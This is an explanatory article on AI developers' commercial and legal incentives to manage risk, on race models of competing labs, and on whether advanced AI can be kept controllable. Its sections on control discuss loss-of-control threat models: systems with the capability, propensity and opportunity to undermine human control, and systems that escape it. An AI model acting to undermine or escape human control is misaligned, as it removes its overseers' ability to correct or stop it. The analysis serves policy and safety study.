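# AI developers' incentives to manage risk, and whether advanced AI can be kept under control

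## The two claims and the terms they rest on

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta are among the best known. Critics of these companies make two claims. The incentive claim is that neither the market nor the law gives frontier developers enough reason to build safeguards. The control claim is that nobody can guarantee human control over AI systems once they become capable enough.

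The two claims are often made together. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warned that the company and its competitors were racing to build systems they "may not be able to control", as Sharma (2026) reported in *From AI race to AI brakes*. But the claims need different evidence. Sales, fines, court awards and the cost of a delayed launch help show whether companies have reason to take care, while experiments and proofs help show whether that care would work. Either claim could be true without the other, since a company with every reason to be careful could still build a system it cannot stop, and a careless one could build a system that is easy to manage.

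### How much reason is enough

The strong form of the incentive claim is that frontier developers have no commercial or legal reason to build safeguards. The weak form is that they have some reason, but less than society needs them to have. A *safeguard* is any technical or organisational measure meant to prevent an AI system from causing harm. In a carpentry workshop, the guard over the saw blade is a technical measure, and the rule that apprentices never use the saw alone is an organisational one.

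A single counterexample is enough to refute the strong form, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell offers one. In a passage quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020), he wrote that the domestic robot industry would be out of business if a badly designed robot cooked the family cat for dinner. Companies can also lose in court. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review of the evidence with contributions from over 100 experts, notes that tort, criminal and contract law already apply to AI companies, though how well those laws fit AI remains uncertain.

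Critics from inside the industry tend to assert the weak form. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in 2026, said AI companies were "underinvesting in safety", according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* (Singh, 2026). This charge implies that the companies invest something in safety, and it makes sense only relative to some standard of how much would be enough.

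Economists use the term *externality* for a cost of someone's action that falls on others and so is left out of the decision. A household that burns damp wood saves money on fuel while its neighbours breathe most of the smoke. The household breathes some of it too, so it has a reason to buy dry wood, but not a strong enough one. Bengio and colleagues make a similar point about AI, that private companies have less incentive to invest in preventing harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Their example is sexual imagery that people make with AI tools without the consent of the person shown. The victim suffers psychological and social harm that adds nothing to the cost of developing the tool.

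Suppose a safeguard costs a developer *C* and reduces the expected harm (its probability times its size) by *B*, and the developer would bear a share *s* of that harm through lawsuits, fines and lost customers. Society gains from the safeguard whenever *B* > *C*, but the developer gains only when *sB* > *C*. In the strong form of the claim, *s* is zero. In the weak form, *s* is between zero and one, and the worthwhile safeguards that go unbuilt are those for which *C* falls between *sB* and *B*. For example, suppose a safeguard costs $10 million and prevents $100 million of expected harm. A developer that would bear 5% of the harm saves only $5 million, so it has no financial reason to build the safeguard. A developer that would bear 20% has a reason to build it, because it saves $20 million, which is more than the safeguard costs.

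Developers may need outside incentives to guard against even the worst cases. A catastrophe that killed everyone would kill them too, which gives them a reason for care. But a company's owners and staff are a minute fraction of eight billion people, so their own loss would be far smaller than the total at stake.

Nearly all the evidence on companies' incentives helps to estimate *s* or *C*, and so bears on the weak form. *C* includes engineers' salaries and any sales lost to a rival while extra testing delays a release. The weak form would be false if customers, courts and regulators punished every mishap beyond the harm it did, because *s* would then exceed one and developers would have reason to spend too much on safety. A weak incentive does not prove that a given company neglects safety, since people also build safeguards out of conviction.

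### Directing, correcting and stopping a system

People use "control" loosely, but the argument about AI depends on distinguishing three ideas. *Alignment* is the degree to which a system pursues what its developers intend. A house-sitter who wants the plants to live as much as the owners do is aligned with them. *Corrigibility* is a system's disposition to accept correction and shutdown without resisting or manipulating anyone. A cook who is sure the sauce needs salt, but puts the salt down when the head chef tells her to, is corrigible. *Controllability* is the degree to which people can reliably direct, correct and stop a system, including when it would act otherwise. A driving instructor with a second brake pedal can stop the car whatever the learner intends.

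A system can have one of these properties without the others. A badly aligned system is still controllable as long as people can stop it. Corrigibility makes control easier because nobody has to overpower a system that cooperates, but a developer who relies on it is trusting a disposition that training may have failed to instil.

Engineers have a narrower definition. *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), a technical specification from ISO and IEC, the two main international standards bodies, defines controllability as the property that allows a controller to intervene in a system's functioning. The system must be able to represent its state to the controller and to accept and execute the controller's instructions. A system that can no longer receive or carry out feasible instructions is in an "out of control state", whose possible causes include interrupted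 communications and a shortage of resources. Control also takes time, energy and materials, and has side effects.

Control requires that a system show its state, because the ability to intervene is of little use without that information. Frontier models meet this condition poorly. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers often cannot trace how a particular input leads to a particular output, so a developer may have a working off switch without knowing when to use it.

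Even a system that accepts instructions has to interpret them. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, distinguishes four kinds of control by imagining a passenger in a self-driving car who says "Please stop the car!"

- Under *explicit* control the car stops immediately, even in the middle of the highway.
- Under *implicit* control it stops at the first safe opportunity, perhaps on the shoulder of the road.
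- Under *aligned* control it works out that the passenger is probably looking for a toilet, and pulls over at the first rest stop.
- Under *delegated* control it does not wait for an instruction at all. It stops at the gym, because it believes the passenger would benefit from a workout.

At each step, the car relies less on the passenger's words and more on its own judgement. Explicit control leaves the final decision to the passenger, which may get him killed. Delegated control may be good for him, but Yampolskiy says the AI is then in control. He concludes that no arrangement offers both control and safety, because people in charge will sometimes give contradictory or malicious orders, and a machine in charge leaves people subject to its decisions.

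That conclusion seems too quick. The four kinds describe how a car interprets a request, and a car could interpret requests in the aligned way and still have an emergency handle that stops it regardless, as many trains do. Yampolskiy would presumably answer that a fool or a criminal might pull the handle, but societies already manage that problem in trains and power stations by deciding who gets access. It is harder to say whether a system much more capable than its operators would leave the handle working.

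*Loss of control* is a situation in which a system acts outside human direction and people cannot readily stop it. Bengio and colleagues concentrate on severe cases, in which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. They say such a case would require a system with the capability to undermine control, a propensity to use that capability harmfully, and a deployment that gives it the opportunity. A developer can therefore lower the risk without solving alignment, for instance by denying a capable system access to the internet or to bank accounts. Bengio and colleagues set aside what they call passive loss of control, in which people rely on AI for so many decisions that they are in charge only in name, even though no system ever resists an order.

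### Having control and being able to show it

Three statements about a system are easy to confuse: that people control it now, that people could control it given the right design and enough effort, and that people can show in advance that they will control it. The first is true of a driver whose car has stopped at every red light this morning. The second is true if any brakes could hold the same car on an icy mountain pass. A brake test before the journey supports the third, because it gives the passengers reason to be confident that the car will stop. *Assurance* is confidence, justified by proof, testing or argument, that a system will behave as claimed.

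An AI system's good behaviour today gives little reason for confidence in a more capable successor, or in the same system in a setting where nobody has tried it. A missing test does not mean that the controls on a system are faulty, but it matters when deciding whether to use the system where a failure could harm people, which is why the control claim is mainly about assurance.

The claim about control has a weak form and a strong form. The weak form is that nobody can currently give assurance that people will keep control of sufficiently capable systems. The strong form is that nobody ever will, because controlling such systems is impossible. Bengio and colleagues support something close to the weak form even for existing models. They write that computer scientists cannot yet provide robust, quantifiable assurances that an AI system will avoid specific harmful behaviours, whereas systems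 in mature safety-critical industries often have to meet a numerical reliability threshold. Yampolskiy defends the strong form, holding that the best anyone can hope for is "safer" AI, never completely safe AI. He limits this to advanced systems, and grants that a program that plays noughts and crosses is fully controllable because a person can verify its source code.

The words "impossible" and "guarantee" can mislead in this debate. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI risk whom Yampolskiy quotes at length, distinguishes a mathematical proof of impossibility, based on stated axioms, from the much weaker claim "I can't see any way to do that". He says that he had always used "impossible" in the weaker sense. As for "guarantee", no airline can guarantee that an aircraft will never crash, but people fly because the failure rate is known and low. Similarly, an argument that rules out perfect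 safety does not rule out a very small, measured risk. Yampolskiy replies that there is no such thing as partial safety where extinction is possible. His reply is strongest if a single failure would be irreparable, which his opponents dispute.

### How the two claims depend on each other

How much developers' incentives matter depends on how much it costs to keep advanced AI under control. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), an early statement of the company's strategy, describes a range of scenarios for how hard safety might be. Working out what safeguards would cost in each scenario shows what that scenario would mean for the claim about incentives.

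Advanced AI may be cheap to control. In Anthropic's optimistic scenario, techniques that already existed in 2023, such as training a model on people's ratings of its answers, are largely sufficient for alignment. Weak incentives may then be enough. If the safeguard in the earlier example cost $1 million instead of $10 million, the developer would build it without any prompting, even though it bears only 5% of the harm.

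Control may instead be possible but expensive. In Anthropic's intermediate scenario, a substantial scientific and engineering effort can succeed. Incentives then decide the outcome, because the most important safeguards are expensive, and those are the most likely to leave society better off but not the developer. New laws, heavier liability or a shared limit on speed could each change what developers build.

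Or control may be impossible above some level of capability. For a system beyond that level, *B* is zero whatever a developer spends, and no value of *s* makes a safeguard effective, so only limits on what anyone builds help. Anthropic drew the same conclusion about its pessimistic scenario, writing that "we must not develop or deploy very advanced AI systems" if it holds. Incentives still matter, but here they affect whether a developer forgoes the product and its revenue altogether.

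All three could be true of different systems. Control is trivial for the noughts-and-crosses program, may be expensive for the agents that companies sell today, and may be impossible for a superintelligence, meaning an AI that substantially surpasses people at everything. It is also not obvious from the outside which case applies. Anthropic warned that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist. A developer with little reason to take care also has little reason to fund research into which case applies.

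The question of control also depends on the question of incentives, because several optimistic forecasts about control are essentially forecasts about incentives. The researcher Tobias Baumann, whom Yampolskiy quotes, put the chance of successful alignment at about 80%, partly because he expected people to devote large resources to the problem once its seriousness became apparent. Yudkowsky said he would feel very relaxed about an eventual solution if humanity had 200 years and no penalty for failure. Both statements allow for a solution in principle, but the outcome depends on how much time and money people actually spend.

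In 2026 Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, argues that fears of an unstoppable AI takeover are overblown, while Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) expects superintelligence built with current methods to go catastrophically wrong, as TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) records. Dario Amodei and Alexandr Wang hold views between these two. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks an extra year or two of alignment work could substantially reduce the risk, according to Sharma. In Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, Wang, of Meta, calls a good outcome possible but probably not on the industry's "default path".

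MIRI's position is weaker than the strong control claim because it concerns only the field's present methods and understanding, but it leads to much the same policy. In *The Problem*, which sets out the institute's case, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) look to an aggressive policy response to avert catastrophe.

These people disagree more about causes and forecasts than about values. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract the reasoning of guests on 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, then compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic conclusions about existential risk. The two conclusions contradicted each other in 7,526 of the pairs. Of the underlying disagreements, 40.1% concerned what causes what, 25.7% concerned forecasts, and only 11.1% concerned what is desirable. These percentages are rough, because one host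 chose the guests and the models had to infer many premises that speakers left unstated. In the comparison of LeCun with Yampolskiy, both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether capability will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace, and about whether the world could recover from a failure.

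## How competition rewards speed over safety

A company that causes a catastrophe can lose at most what it owns. If a frontier developer worth $1 trillion did $100 trillion of damage, its share of the harm, the *s* of the previous section, would be at most 1%, and other people would bear the rest.

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models a company deciding when to release an AI technology that may be unsafe. If the technology is unsafe, society suffers a harm *D* and the company pays *L*, which is at most *D*. If it is safe, the company earns a profit of 1 and consumers gain a further benefit *C*. A company without rivals releases its product at the best time for society if *L* = *D*/(1 + *C*). If consumers gain three times as much as the company earns, for example, the company should bear a quarter of the harm. If it had to pay for all of the harm, it would hold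 back products that society would be better off having, because it doesn't receive the benefit to consumers. But a developer that bears only 1% of the harm takes the right amount of care only if consumers gain 99 times what it earns.

All this applies even to a company that has no competitors. Competition adds another reason to hurry, because somebody else may get there first.

### Two companies and one prize

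A *race model* is a mathematical model in which developers competing to be first choose between speed and safety. The following example is only an illustration, with numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy.

Two companies compete for a prize worth 100, and each can be careful or fast. If they go at the same speed, each has an even chance of winning. A company that is fast while its rival is careful wins 80% of the time. Every fast company adds 5 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe, which would wipe out both companies' stakes. The average payoffs are:

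| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A gets 50, B gets 50 | A gets 19, B gets 76 |
| **A is fast** | A gets 76, B gets 19 | A gets 45, B gets 45 |

The 76 is 80% of the prize multiplied by the 95% chance of no catastrophe. A does better by being fast whether B is careful (76 rather than 50) or fast (45 rather than 19). B faces the same choice, so both go fast and get 45 each, although both could have had 50 by being careful. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

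A company that speeds up while its rival stays careful gains 26. It takes 30 from the rival by improving its odds of winning, but loses 4 because a catastrophe might destroy its winnings. The rival loses 31, so the two companies together are 5 worse off.

Being fast remains the better choice for each company until the added risk per company reaches 37.5%, because 62.5% of 80 is 50. At 37%, both companies would still choose to be fast, although the chance of a catastrophe would be 74% and each company would expect 13 instead of 50. The table counts only the companies' gains, so it would not change if a catastrophe also caused outsiders a loss of 10,000. Two fast companies adding 5 points of risk each would then impose an average loss of 1,000 on outsiders, ten times the value of the prize.

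### Safety as a handicap

The formal study of AI races begins with *Racing to the Precipice* by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, published as a report in 2013 and as a journal article in 2016. In their model, *n* teams compete to build the first true AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works without disaster. A team that chooses a safety level of 0.8 therefore lowers its score by 0.8 and has a 20% chance of causing a disaster if it wins.

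In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is called "enmity". At *e* = 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Among companies, *e* would largely reflect how much of the reward goes to the winner. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which adapts the model to firms, notes that a firm may prefer a rival's success to a disaster if the advantage of being first is not especially strong.

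Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team gains by changing its choice alone. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of *μ*/(*en*), or complete safety if that figure is above 1. If *μ* = 2 and *e* = 1, two teams take every precaution and there is no risk, while five teams choose a safety level of 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. Halving the five teams' enmity, *e*, to 0.5 cuts that chance to 20%.

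More information makes disaster more likely in this model. With two teams and the same *μ* and *e*, the chance of disaster is zero if neither team knows either team's capability, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if each also knows the other's. A team has a reason to cut corners on safety if it learns that it is weak, or if it is leading and sees a rival close behind.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs a wide range of mental tasks at or above human level. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which improves its chance of building AGI first, and safety, which makes AGI less dangerous but delays it. When more firms split the same total resources, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster.

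Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but whether it raises or lowers the risk depends on how many firms there are. When there are few, each may spend enough of the extra resources on safety to reduce the risk. Limiting computing power could therefore increase the risk in a market with few firms. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

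### Racing at a loss

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that above a critical number of firms, the firms keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. For example, suppose that two companies can race, that whoever wins has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, that a safe win is worth 100 to the winner, and that each company loses 200 in a catastrophe. Winning is then worth −50 on average. But a company that stays out while its rival wins has the same 50% chance of losing 200 and no chance of the prize, so staying out is worth −100. If it enters and wins half the time, it can expect −75. Each company therefore enters, although both would be better off if neither did.

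This may explain why some executives warn about AI while spending billions on it. Bueno de Mesquita adds that their calls for industry-wide rules may not be purely public-spirited, since rules that bind every firm relieve each one of the pressure to sacrifice safety.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a starker result, that the size of the catastrophe has no deterrent effect on the race at all. Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, restates the payoffs. Let *V* be the value of the technology, *I* the cost of developing it, *π* the probability that it is safe and *D* the damage to each company if it is not. The follower gets a share *S* of the value and the leader gets the rest:

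- Leader: (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*
- Follower: *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*

A company moves first once leading has a higher payoff than following. Both payoffs include the term (1 − *π*)*D*, so it cancels out of the comparison, and this happens when *V* exceeds *I*/((1 − 2*S*)*π*). But leading makes a profit on average only if *V* exceeds (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*)/((1 − *S*)*π*), which depends on *D*. Tan calls the range between the two values the "suicide region".

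For example, suppose the cost is 10, the follower's share is 20%, the probability of safety is 90% and the damage is 1,000. Companies start to race once the technology is worth about 19, but the leader can expect to break even only once it is worth about 153. Doubling the damage raises the break-even value to about 292 but does not change the value at which companies start to race.

The cancellation depends on a company facing the same risk whether it leads or follows. In the two-company example above, each fast company added some risk of its own, so a large enough risk would have deterred it from going fast. Much of the disagreement between race models is about whether holding back makes the catastrophe less likely or another company causes it instead.

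### When a selfish company would slow down

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when profit-seeking companies would slow down without government orders. Two companies choose how fast to advance at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Safety research advances at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1, whatever the companies do. There is no danger while the more advanced company stays within the limit safety research has reached. Beyond that limit, a disaster could end both companies' profits, and the risk does not fall as the gap widens. Each company's profit grows at rate *α* with its own capability and shrinks at rate *β* with its rival's.

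The outcome depends on how dangerous racing is. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger in one number, the effective hazard, and compare it with two cutoffs.

- Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), racing is an equilibrium and lasting restraint is not. Each company earns more from a race than from keeping pace with safety research.
- Between (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*)*α*, both racing and restraint are equilibria. The companies would rather go slowly together, but a company that slows down alone may simply lose its lead.
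- Above (1 − *g*)*α*, restraint is an equilibrium and racing at every opportunity is not. The danger is so great that a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and safety research at half of full speed, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If safety research moves at nine-tenths of full speed, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2, because a company that slows to the pace of safety research then gives up little growth. Funding safety research can therefore make restraint easier to sustain as well as making the systems safer.

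Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain. A company that can develop a model before its rival finds out can build a lead that the rival's response will not erase. If safety research halves the speed of development, a company that secretly races for six months gains a lead equal to three months' work at full speed. When the danger is in the middle range, restraint can collapse if rivals take too long to discover the racing.

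*Racing to Ruin* (2026), a companion paper by the same two economists, models a race in which stopping is permanent. It finds that very noisy monitoring allows equilibria in which neither company ever stops and disaster is certain. When monitoring is precise enough, every equilibrium ends in a stop, though each company would prefer the other to stop first. With an intermediate level of trust, both an immediate stop and a race to ruin are possible, while high trust makes an endless race between two rational companies very unlikely.

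Armstrong and colleagues found that information about rivals was dangerous, while Fudenberg and Koh found that it helps. The results are compatible because they concern different kinds of information. In the first study, companies know how strong their rivals are before making a single, final decision, so they can tell when cutting corners would let them win. Fudenberg and Koh consider companies that see what their rivals do over time and can respond to restraint by showing restraint themselves.

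People may not become more cautious as danger increases. In the experiment behind *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), paired participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe choices brought faster progress and higher immediate payoffs but added to a risk capped at 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The planned comparison between the groups did not support an effect of the maximum risk, and participants' appetite for risk did not explain their behaviour. Their opponent's choices, their own early choices and the fear of falling behind mattered more.

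*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes an idealised race of this kind. In each round, a company that develops unsafely earns 2.4 if its opponent is safe and 2.0 if its opponent is unsafe, while a company that develops safely earns 1.0 and 0.6 respectively. The accumulated risk threatens only the winner, or both companies if they tie. The game therefore tests how people respond to a contest, but provides little evidence about a danger that everyone shares. Ordinary participants playing for small stakes may also behave differently from a board of directors. Still, the experiment shows that people can race for reasons other than expected profit.

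### Letting a rival go first

Competition can also slow companies down. When Choi and colleagues add a second company to their model, each can launch now or test for a period and launch later. A launch reveals whether the product is safe, and the two products may share flaws because many AI systems come from similar foundations. The company that launches first keeps more than half the market if its rival joins later.

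Suppose each product has a 52% chance of being unsafe, the company's liability equals one period's profit from a safe product, and both periods matter equally. Suppose also that testing catches every flaw and that the two products are either both safe or both unsafe. A company that launches at once loses, on average, 4% of a safe product's profit in the first period. Waiting would avoid that loss. But if the first mover keeps 70% of the market, launching ahead of the rival is worth an extra 9.6% of that profit in the second period. Both companies therefore launch, although both would have earned more if both had waited.

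If the first mover keeps only 55%, the gain falls to 0.024, and each company launches if it expects its rival to launch and otherwise waits. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by FOMO, the fear of missing out. If the first mover keeps 52%, both wait.

When tests are poor and the products are very similar, companies may wait too long instead of racing. Each company learns more from its rival's launch than from its own testing, so it would like the rival to take the risk. As a result, fewer companies launch early than would maximise their joint profits. In one version of the model, the main problem changes from reckless racing to excessive waiting once the chance that a product is unsafe rises above 50%. Above about 73%, no company launches early, with or without competition.

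Companies in the model wait too long only when judged by their own profits. When the harm to society is large, the best outcome is usually for no company to launch early. Choi and colleagues also assume that a company can withdraw an unsafe product before it does further damage. That assumption is reasonable for a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, but not for a system that has escaped human control.

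### Eighteen months against sixty-nine

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to measure how much competition speeds up AI companies. He covers what he calls the takeoff period, from a model that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three companies each choose what share of their computing power to spend on making models more capable. Safety research gets 5%, and the rest goes to serving customers. The danger rises with capability and falls as safety researchers learn more, so slower progress gives them time to catch up. A catastrophe at any company ruins all three.

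Arriving early improves a company's chance of winning a commercial prize but does not guarantee it. A company a year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other wins 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three are level.

Gan compares this race with the outcome under a *common rule*, a limit on speed or risk that binds every competing developer. His rule sets the research share at the level that maximises the companies' joint payoff.

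| Situation | Computing power spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three companies, prize awarded by lottery | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two companies racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
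| Four or five companies racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

The difference comes from how much safety a company demands in return for a month's delay. Gan measures that safety as a reduction in cumulative hazard, a running total of the risk over the takeoff period. Under the common rule, another month's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the total by at least 0.0025, enough to make up for receiving profits later. A racing company demands a reduction of about 0.083, 33 times as much. Of that, 0.005 is due to the company treating two-thirds of the hazard from its own speed as its rivals' problem, and 0.075 is due to delay lowering its chance of winning the prize.

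Gan's estimate of how much the contest for the prize adds to the risk of catastrophe depends on whether he removes the contest first or second. If he removes it first, by awarding the prize through a lottery, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. If he first makes each company count all the hazard that its own research adds, the chance falls to 33%, and the contest explains only the remaining 39% of the gap. The order matters because the contest and the uncounted hazard multiply each other's effects. A company that counts only a third of the danger gives three times as much weight to every advantage of speed, including better odds of winning. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap.

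One careful company does not reduce the risk much by itself. If it cuts capability research to the level of the common rule, its rivals reduce theirs only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe then falls to 57%, which is about 27% of the improvement the rule would bring if every company followed it. More safety research also has a limited effect. If all three companies raise it from 5% to 25% of their computing power, they respond by racing harder, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 53.6%. For the same reason, Gan expects that the voluntary White House accord of September 2026 will not slow the race. The accord has companies' safety controls audited but does not limit their speed.

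Open publication would, in principle, slow the race. If every company published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each company's research would affect everyone's progress as well as the danger they share. The companies would then choose the same pace as they would under the common rule. In practice, companies publish late and keep some work private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

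### What the numbers rest on

Only one of Gan's two headline figures, the 69 months, is a prediction from his model. He takes the 18 months and the 75% chance of catastrophe from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also sets the strength of competition so that racing companies choose to spend 50% of their computing power on capability research. Gan says the figures describe a scenario and are not estimates of the real risk.

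If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the common rule lowers it to 3.8%, a much smaller gain in percentage points. The contest then accounts for 69% of the gap when removed first, 20% when removed second, and 44% on average. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with a median estimate of 5 to 10%. The surveys do not assume a takeoff at full speed, so they are not directly comparable, but their estimates fall outside the range his baseline can handle. Below about 11.8%, impatience and the neglect of rivals' losses are enough to push companies past the 50% share without any contest. A smaller danger may therefore make companies less cautious, though their haste would also do less harm.

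In every model where slowing down helps, it does so only if something useful happens in the extra time. Gan shows this by removing safety learning from his model. Slower development then only prolongs people's exposure to dangerous systems, and even the common rule would not slow development. His results therefore support a pause only if safety research would make useful progress during it.

Another objection is that safety need not slow development. Armstrong and colleagues assume that each unit of safety reduces progress by one unit, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues assume that the two compete for one budget. The conflict is weaker than both models assume if a safeguard also makes a product more reliable and so easier to sell, which the next section discusses. But removing this trade-off does not end the race. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, companies spend nothing on safety and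 cannot slow safety research, yet they still develop AI faster than that research advances when the danger to their profits is low.

The incentive to race depends heavily on the value of coming second. Suppose that in the two-company example the winner gets 70 and the loser 30, instead of 100 and nothing. A fast company with a careful rival would then expect 62 before allowing for risk, and speed would stop being worthwhile once each company added about 19% to the chance of catastrophe, down from 37.5%. With a split of 55 to 45, that threshold falls below 6%. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) applies similar reasoning to countries. It treats the size of the winner's advantage as an open question and argues that self-interest could lead governments to a moratorium on superintelligence.

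*Against racing to AGI* (2025), which is also about countries, rejects the prisoner's dilemma as a model of the race. It argues that people overestimate what a winner gains and underestimate the risks of racing, and that when one side races, the other becomes more likely to race too. If that is right, the 76 in the table is too high, because the careful rival would not stay careful for long. The argument is persuasive where rivals can see and respond to each other's moves, but less so for a company that expects its rivals to race whatever it does.

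### What holds across the models

The most robust result is that companies hurry more when the reward for being first is bigger. This holds in all three models, although Armstrong and colleagues represent the reward as enmity, Choi and colleagues as market share, and Gan as the prize. A policy that reduced the winner's advantage would help in each model, even though the models differ on nearly everything else.

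More competitors usually mean more danger, but not always. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, extra teams can lower the risk if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than corner-cutting. The winner is then less likely to be a weak team that took chances. In Gan's model, if each company adds its own source of hazard, each may choose to go more slowly as more join, but total risk still rises in the cases he calculates, which range from one company to five.

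Restraint works better when everyone takes part, but the models differ on how rivals respond when one company slows down. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect rivals to slow down too, provided the company's commitment is credible. In Gan's model, a little restraint by one company can make rivals speed up if the prize is small relative to what each company keeps whether or not it wins.

Agreement among the companies would not always be enough, though. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, both companies earn more by racing than by keeping pace with safety research when the danger is low, so neither would want a common rule. Outsiders might still want one, because a risk the companies would accept for profit could cause large losses for everyone else. Only someone who takes those losses into account, such as a government, would have a reason to impose the rule.

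These models support only the weak form of the incentive claim, not the strong one. In the two-company example, a fast company loses 4 of its expected 80 to the risk of catastrophe, which is a real reason for care but less than the 30 it gains by being fast. Whether a greater danger would make a company slow down depends on the model. It would in the two-company example and in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where a company that slows down makes its own future safer, but not in Tan's, where the company faces the same danger either way. An executive who believes that a rival will build the system regardless is reasoning as Tan's companies do, so a more frightening forecast gives that executive no reason to slow down.

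## What customers, staff and investors reward

Race models leave out most of a developer's ordinary business. Frontier developers sell products, and a buyer who loses money when a model misbehaves will pay more for one that misbehaves less often. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, works out how much safety this willingness to pay can produce.

### How a customer's losses give the provider a reason for care

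Tsoy imagines one provider that sells access to a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot. The chatbot cuts an agency's costs, but it may give a traveller bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, and the agency then loses some of its reputation or pays a fine. The provider first decides how much data to use for safety training. Each agency then negotiates its fee, decides whether to train the model further on its own data, and competes for travellers.

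Tsoy sets an agency's cost per sale at *a* + *b*/*x*ᵝ, where *x* is the effective amount of safety data behind the agency's chatbot. The cost with a perfectly trained model is *a*, the extra cost when the model has only its baseline safety training is *b*, and *β* measures how quickly more training removes that extra cost. Tsoy bases the formula on scaling laws, which describe how a model's errors fall as its training data grows.

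An agency keeps adding data until the next item saves no more than it costs. If each item costs *λ*, and each one-unit rise in the agency's cost per sale reduces its profit by *A*, it stops at *x* items, where *x*ᵝ⁺¹ = *βAb*/*λ*. With *β* = 1, *Ab* = 10,000 and *λ* = 1, it stops at 100 items. It would stop at 200 if accidents became four times as costly, and would add no data if accidents cost it nothing.

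The provider pays nothing when an accident happens, but it still gains from preventing accidents because it negotiates fees that give it part of whatever a safer model saves the agency. Suppose ten agencies pay flat subscriptions and the provider captures half of each one's savings. Each item of data costs an agency 1 and the provider a twentieth of that, but the provider's data is less relevant to travel, so *n* items count for only √*n*. The provider collects 2,500 items, which count for 50 at every agency, and each agency adds 50 of its own to reach 100. The provider spends 125 and earns about 250 in extra fees.

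If the provider collected 10,000 items instead, the agencies would not need to collect any. The total cost of data would fall from 625 to 500 with no loss of safety. But the provider would spend 500 to earn 500, so it stops at 2,500 items. The agencies as a group would gain by paying it to collect more, but they negotiate separately, and only after the provider has spent the money. In this example, they make up the shortfall themselves at extra cost. Where customers do no safety training of their own, the shortfall can leave the product less safe.

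Competition among the agencies pushes them towards safety, whereas in a race between developers it does the opposite. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals, which benefits that agency but adds no customers to the industry as a whole. If the ten agencies sell moderately similar trips (0.5 on Tsoy's scale, where 1 means identical), each agency's chatbot ends up with twice as much safety data as would maximise their joint profit.

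Adding competitors doesn't necessarily make products safer, because each agency in a crowded market serves fewer travellers and so has less to gain from a safer chatbot. With the same numbers, each agency would settle for a third less safety data if there were ten agencies than if there were two.

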